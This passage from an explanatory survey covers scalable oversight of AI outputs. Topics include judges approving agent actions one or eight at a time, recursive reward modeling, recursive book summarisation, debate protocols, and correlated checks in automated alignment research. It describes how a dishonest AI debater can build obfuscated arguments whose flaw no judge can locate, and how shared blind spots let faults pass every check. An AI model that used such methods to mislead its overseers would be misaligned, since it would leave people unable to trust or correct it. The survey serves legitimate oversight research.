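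They also compared which faults each view revealed. Judges that saw single steps or passages were better at noticing that an agent had stopped making progress, or that a passage left out evidence or was badly written. Judges that saw everything were better at noticing shallow reflection and answers that drifted away from the question, which can happen even when the passages are accurate and well sourced.

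This division is tentative. The introduction to *Time to REFLECT* claims that the narrow view helps most with large structural failures that a judge must trace across stages, which is hard to reconcile with the later analysis. The researchers also put every fault in a single step or passage. A passage that drifts off topic is itself faulty, although a judge needs to know the question to see that. None of the 472 pairs contained a fault that came from combining two sound parts.

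A judge can also see everything while judging only one part. In one test in *JuICE* (2026), a judge sees the user's question and the full response, and decides whether a given sentence contains a cultural or linguistic error. The rest of a long text can't dilute this verdict as it can a single overall score, but the judge must still notice which part of the context matters.

### Approving one action or eight

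Some AI agents take actions that are hard to undo, such as making purchases or issuing refunds, so another model may check their plans first. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies how many planned actions the checking model should approve at once, which it calls the unit of verification.

They took correct plans for a shop's customer service agent and replaced one action with a wrong one that the shop's software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order or exchanging an item for a version the customer hadn't requested. The judge then saw one, two, three, five or eight planned actions, the last of which was either the wrong action or the correct one. The agent had already carried out every action before these, and the judge could see the results.

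The researchers measured how well a judge separates bad plans from good ones:

```
J = (share of bad plans rejected) − (share of good plans rejected)
```

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that rejects everything catches every error but scores 1 − 1 = 0. Each table cell shows the percentage of bad plans rejected, the percentage of good plans rejected, and J.

| Actions judged at once | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
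| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.5 / 41.9 / 0.35 | 95.5 / 9.7 / 0.86 | 98.5 / 3.2 / 0.95 |
| 2 | 79.5 / 19.4 / 0.60 | 100 / 29.0 / 0.71 | 100 / 19.4 / 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.5 / 54.8 / 0.35 | 99.0 / 54.8 / 0.44 | 100 / 32.3 / 0.68 |
| 5 | 91.5 / 80.6 / 0.11 | 99.5 / 90.3 / 0.09 | 100 / 74.2 / 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0 / 93.5 / 0.04 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 |

The judges caught more errors in longer batches because they were rejecting more of everything, so the errors caught alone make longer batches look safer. With eight actions, two judges rejected every good plan. All six judges in the study did best with one or two actions, both in the shop and in a second setting where agents used several apps. The shop had only 31 good plans, so each one shifts the result by about three percentage points. The second setting had 200, and scores fell less there. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, fell from 0.66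 to 0.29.

Missing information explains much of this. If an agent plans to look up an order and then exchange an item from it, a judge that sees both actions before either has happened can't check the exchange against the order. The researchers tested this by giving Llama the results that the earlier actions would have produced. With eight actions, it then rejected 29% of the good plans instead of 94%, and J rose from 0.04 to 0.49. When they replaced the results with meaningless filler of the same length, it still rejected more than 90%. In the second setting, the real results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

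In this study, the judge that approves one action knows the goal and the results of everything the agent has already done, while the judge of eight actions has less information. Approving one action at a time is therefore closer to testing changes in a merge queue than to part-by-part review, where the judge's view is narrow.

### The two-step errors

Han and colleagues also built 100 cases that should have favoured longer batches. Each contained two altered actions, the first coming one, two or four steps before the second. The first action alone did no harm, since the agent's work ended in the same state as under the correct plan, but the two together did lasting harm. A judge that has to see both actions should do better once the batch is long enough to include them.

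Llama did worse. Its best J with batches of up to three actions was 0.45 higher than its best with five or eight. It caught every error at every batch length, but the share of good plans it rejected rose from 49% with one action to 100% with eight. Two other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.50 and 0.88.

However, the second action was harmful on its own in all 100 cases because it replaced an action that the customer needed, so a judge could reject the plan without noticing the first action. The researchers had predicted that judges would catch more errors once a batch covered both actions, but judges already caught all of them with shorter batches. The researchers therefore describe the prediction as untested. The 0.45 shows that long batches led to needless rejections even with two-step errors, but not that a judge can find a joint failure by looking at one part.

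In a true joint failure, two actions would each be acceptable alone but not together. Suppose a customer sets a spending limit of $100 and the agent plans two purchases of $60. Either purchase is within the limit, but together they exceed it. A judge that approves one action at a time could still catch this, because the first purchase would be in the history when it reviewed the second. If two agents planned one purchase each and separate judges approved them at the same moment, neither judge would have the other purchase in its history.

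### Does length itself do the damage?

Judges sometimes do worse because they have more to read. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) asked five models to find known errors in scientific papers, once with the full paper and once with only the page that contained the error. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found 8.5 percentage points more of the errors with the single page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained about two points, and a smaller Qwen model gained nothing. The comparison covered only 36 cases, so 8.5 points is about three errors. It also left out errors that spanned several sections, which a single page would not reveal, and errors in mathematics, because a page of a proof often depends on notation from elsewhere.

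*Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) reports that language models ranked translation systems less accurately when they judged longer texts, and that training on a small amount of data largely removed the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared six datasets and found no general rule that models judge longer texts less accurately, and on one dataset some models judged them more accurately. The best amount of text to show a judge therefore probably depends on the judge, its training and the kind of fault.

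### When every claim is true

Judges that check claims one at a time miss errors in how the claims combine, however carefully they check each one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that language models can write false paragraphs made entirely of true facts by combining facts about different people or things with the same name. For example, a biography might say that Ann Lee was born in Leeds and won an Olympic medal, when one Ann Lee was born in Leeds and a different Ann Lee won the medal.

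FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into separate facts and checks each one, so it scores such paragraphs too highly. Chiang and Lee designed a version that accounts for the ambiguity, and the scores of four widely used models fell by more than 10%. The drop is good evidence of joint failures in AI-written text, but it doesn't show whether a judge that read the whole paragraph would have noticed them, because the study compared two ways of checking facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves whether it is true or false.

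Another option is to check neighbouring parts against each other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, do this for a model's chain of reasoning. Their method checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and properly supports the next. A step can pass the first check and fail the second, and they prove that a verifier using only the first will sometimes miss the place where the problem first becomes visible. Such a verifier may still reject the next step, so the main gain is in identifying which step is at fault. The method's initial check compares only neighbouring steps, so it could miss a conflict between, say, steps 2 and 9.

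### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out how much a judge should see, researchers would need to plant joint failures, such as the clash of date formats described earlier. Suppose one program saves dates and another reads them, each has a day-first and a month-first version, and neither specification fixes the order.

| | Reader expects day first | Reader expects month first |
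| --- | --- | --- |
| Writer puts day first | Works | Fails |
| Writer puts month first | Fails | Works |

Each program meets its own specification and belongs to one working pair and one failing pair, like the four agents in Franco and Gershenson's proof. A judge that sees one program at a time and accepts them all catches neither failing pair, so its J is 0. A judge that rejects every month-first program catches both failing pairs but also rejects one of the two working pairs, so its J is 0.5. As in that proof, no judge that accepts or rejects programs separately can score above 0.5. A judge that sees both programs in a pair can reach a J of 1.

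Researchers could build many such cases, using STALE's method to confirm that each part passes its tests alone, and show them to the same judges in three ways:

- **By part:** the judge sees one program and its specification.
- **By pair:** the judge sees two programs and the requirement that a date must survive being saved and read.
- **Whole:** the judge sees the complete system, with the two programs among perhaps ten or fifty others.

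If judges did much better on pairs than on the whole, the extra material would be hurting their judgment. If they did equally well on both, developers could show the judge everything. The cases should include groups of three parts that fail together even though every pair works, because a judge that sees only pairs cannot catch these faults. Zhang and colleagues found such groups among agent updates.

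Judging parts in pairs also produces more false alarms, because fifty parts form 1,225 pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected 3.2% of good single actions in the shop. A judge with the same error rate on pairs would raise about 39 false alarms on a sound system of fifty parts. The researchers would need to count false alarms for each complete system as well as for each pair.

No published experiment seems to have made this full comparison, though some include parts of it. The benchmark in *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) includes pairs of scientific papers in which researchers altered one paper so that its statements about the other are wrong. A reader needs both papers to find the error, but the altered paper is itself faulty. MontageLie, a benchmark introduced in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025), has the right kind of fault. Its creators rewrote summaries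 of books and television episodes so that each claim was still correct but the story as a whole was false. For example, such a summary could correctly report that a man lost his job and that he drank, but wrongly suggest that the drinking came first.

Researchers could show judges the MontageLie summaries one claim at a time, in pairs of claims, and whole, and count false alarms on the original summaries. The result might not carry over to software. Judges can compare a summary with the book, but they often have no such source for a merged program and must work out for themselves what the whole should do.

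## Dividing the evaluation of a large AI output among many checkers

A single judge often misses faults in a large piece of work, and judging every pair of parts raises too many false alarms. Another option is to give each part to a different checker and have others combine their findings, so that a person reads a short report instead of the whole work. Researchers in scalable oversight have proposed several such schemes, mostly with AI models as the checkers.

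### Assistants that help judge a harder task

In reward modeling, a model learns to predict people's judgments of an AI agent's work, and the agent trains to score well on those predictions. This works only if people can judge the work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, proposes recursive reward modeling for work that people can't judge unaided:

1. Train a first agent on a task that a person can judge alone, such as summarising a plot.
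2. Let that agent help the person judge a harder task, and train a second agent on those judgments.
3. Let the second agent help with a still harder task, and so on.

A person judging a fantasy novel, for example, could rely on assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel.

The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues add that the assistants' tasks must cover every aspect of the work, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect nobody assesses. They suggest having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the assistants' small mistakes would grow into larger ones at higher levels.

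To catch a joint failure, someone must be assigned to check whether the parts fit together, and the reports that person receives must contain the facts the fit depends on. Suppose one checker reads the cache patch from the price service and another reads the bulk-update patch. A third reads only their reports and decides whether a lookup will always return the current price.

| | Reports without the invariant | Reports with the invariant |
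| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker 1 (cache) | Lookups are faster, and a lookup after `update_price` returns the new price. | Lookups return a stored copy. Any code that changes a price must delete the stored copy. |
| Checker 2 (bulk update) | `bulk_update` writes all the new prices to the database. | `bulk_update` writes all the new prices to the database. |
| Checker 3 | Approves | Asks whether `bulk_update` deletes the stored copies, learns that it doesn't, and rejects |

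Every statement in the first column of reports is true, and Checker 3 has the right question. But Checker 3 has no reason to suspect that a lookup might return something other than the price in the database. In the second column, Checker 2 doesn't need to know about the cache, because Checker 3 can ask a follow-up question.

Checker 1's better report is a contract like those in assume-guarantee reasoning, but here no verifier will detect if the report leaves out the stored copies. Checker 1 has to realise that the copies matter without having seen `bulk_update`.

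### Summarising a book without reading it

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried divided evaluation in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model based on GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. The final summary had at most 384 tokens, so it was over 300 times shorter than the book, which had about 120,000.

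The people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels was other summaries. This saved time because reading a whole book and writing a summary took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

To test the result, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored 6 in over 5% of cases and 5 in over 15%, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level.

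Dividing the book also caused errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand", meaning to dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A person comparing the summary with the passage might well have accepted it, and the people judging the next level saw only the summary. The researchers expected similar trouble with clues in mystery novels that matter only later, and with feelings that build up through details too small for any chapter summary. The cache invariant is the same kind of detail, since it matters only because of a function in another patch.

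The book summaries also lacked coherence and often read like lists of events. More training on the higher levels could in theory have helped, but a model trained only on each book's opening passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level. When the lower-level summaries were less coherent, people agreed less about which summary of them was better, which made the feedback at higher levels less reliable.

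GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once. Newer models can read a whole novel, so these scores are little guide to how well they would summarise one, but they would face the same difficulty with any work too large to read in one go. Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original text when the summaries seem contradictory or confusing. That might not have helped with the marriage proposal, because the summaries did not seem contradictory or confusing there.

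### One step of an argument each

The research organisation Ought (2020) used claims that were either true or false, whereas the book experiment had no clear right answers. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, either the claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

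The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on about 50 claims. For comparison, some judges saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotes but no subclaims.

| What Ought showed the judges | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

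These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. When a step passed only if about three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, fewer than 60% of the verdicts on full arguments were correct. The study was also too small to show whether the full arguments worked better than quotes alone.

At that second pass mark, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none established that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic view of history.

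This mistake was in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and the judges assigned to check that step missed it. The second expert couldn't help, because the rules allowed only quotes from the review and the problem was missing evidence. The fault in `bulk_update` is also an omission, in that case a missing line. Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as quotes, but had not yet tried it.

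### An opponent who has read everything

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposes having an opponent look for the weak point. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent was more truthful and useful. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge follows only one line of argument, which the agents choose knowing all the other lines they could have taken.

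The paper gives the example of counting primes, shown here with small numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but Alice claims there are seven. In each round she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | Half that Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
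| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 isn't | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her two counts must always add up to the disputed one, so at least one of them will be wrong. With a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds. The judge also checks how the parts combine, which here takes only addition.

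Irving and colleagues prove that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, a very large class that includes finding the best move in many games. The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. For people and real AI systems, debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues think should be tested by experiment. Debate also requires evidence that neither agent can fake.

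*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate between AI agents could work for code review. A reviewing agent says that a function returns a wrong value. The coding agent traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a call to a library. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The dispute is about how the code fits the system it runs in, but the human judge can settle it by looking up the version, without reading the pull request.

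In the price service, an opponent who had read both patches could tell the judge to cut a price with `bulk_update` and then look up that price.

Debate can also fail when claims are each correct but misleading together. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could exploit this in debates between people, because the honest debater had to dispute one claim and none was false. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support together. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that agents who are honest and stick to their task can still disclose information they shouldn't during the debate.

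### Spot checks that expose any error

Debate needs an opponent to find the right place to look, but for formal proofs, the PCP theorem from the early 1990s shows that random spot checks can be enough. Anyone with a complete proof can rewrite it in a longer form so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing ten independent checks is at most 1 in 1,024.

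Rewriting makes this possible by spreading every error across the whole text. A simple method is to take a string of bits and record, for every group of them, whether the group contains an odd number of 1s. If one bit of the original changes, half of these records change. Checking one random bit of the original would probably miss the change, but checking one random record would find a difference half the time. The actual theorem uses shorter encodings.

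Ordinary review doesn't get this benefit, because nobody has rewritten the program to spread its faults around. The theorem also covers only the statement that somebody proved, so somebody would first have to state and prove the requirement for the whole price service.

Debate can combine both ideas. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that whenever a debate of reasonable length can decide a problem, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript. The number of places the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles that number.

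### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The debate theorem depends on its assumption of unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where it is, which they call an obfuscated argument.

Their illustration, slightly tightened here, uses a number with 617 digits called RSA-2048. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, so it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, but nobody knows what that factor is. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, on two grounds:

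- it has no prime factor below some number X, and
- it has no prime factor between X and its square root.

One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factor. The dishonest debater can then split each claim again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who could check 100 of them at random would find the false one less than 10% of the time. An honest argument with 1,024 true steps would look much the same to the judge.

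Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain why factoring is so hard. They worried more about physics because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied, and they had no fix.

An obfuscated argument contains a false step, so it isn't a joint failure, but it shows how much debate depends on an opponent who can locate the fault. This dependence may matter less for software, because an opponent who doesn't know why a program fails can still show the judge a run that returns the wrong price. It matters more when nobody can run the test that would settle the question.

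Later protocols make different compromises. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) guarantees the honest side an advantage even with limited computing power, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

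Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol avoids writing everything out:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one probability, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If neither side knows where it is, Alice can't say which of Bob's probabilities is wrong. The researchers prove that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's wins on average when she is dishonest.

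The drawback is that Alice also loses with some true arguments. Suppose her conclusion requires all of 1,000 steps to be true, and they are. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true instead of 100%, and his doubts are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Alice can win only if her argument survives small changes in Bob's probabilities, a condition the researchers call stability. A coding agent would therefore need enough tests to support its claim even if Bob slightly doubted each one.

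This result is about idealised debaters, and proofs of this kind can contain errors. An early version had one in its main theorem, and three members of the team found and fixed it.

### When the checks share a blind spot

Some conclusions rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence rather than a chain of steps. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. People or agents would combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

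They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the new system is safe. Together, the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave. This is a joint failure because each paper can be correct about its own uncertainty while the overall assessment is far too confident.

Suppose four checks each miss 10% of faults of a given kind. If their misses are independent, the probability that all four miss a particular fault is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If they always miss the same faults, the probability is 1 in 10, which is 1,000 times as high. The table adds two cases in between, in which some faults escape every check and the checks miss the rest independently. Each check still misses 10% of faults overall in these cases.

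| Faults that escape every check | One check misses | All four miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If four checks each miss 10% of faults, and a shared blind spot makes all four miss the same 1%, together they miss about 100 times as many faults as they would if their misses were independent. Measuring each check separately would not reveal this, because each would still miss 10%.

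Part-by-part review has a blind spot of this kind built in, because everyone who reviews only Worker B's patch will miss the stale price.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because the agents share training data and often the same parameters. Human reviewers also share biases, and papers share methods. Checking pairs of papers for common assumptions may not be enough, because three results can be dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

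The paper concludes that neither debate nor recursive reward modeling handles this well yet. Both divide a question into smaller ones whose answers should be easy to recombine, but here each answer is a probability and the answers depend on one another in complicated ways. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment and doesn't measure how strongly AI researchers' errors are correlated.

Its proposals include testing whether agents can combine correlated evidence when the right answer is known. It also suggests having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative results that people could check themselves. Fewer results mean fewer hidden connections, but if the agent leaves out a fact the checkers need, they are in the same position as Checker 3 without the invariant.
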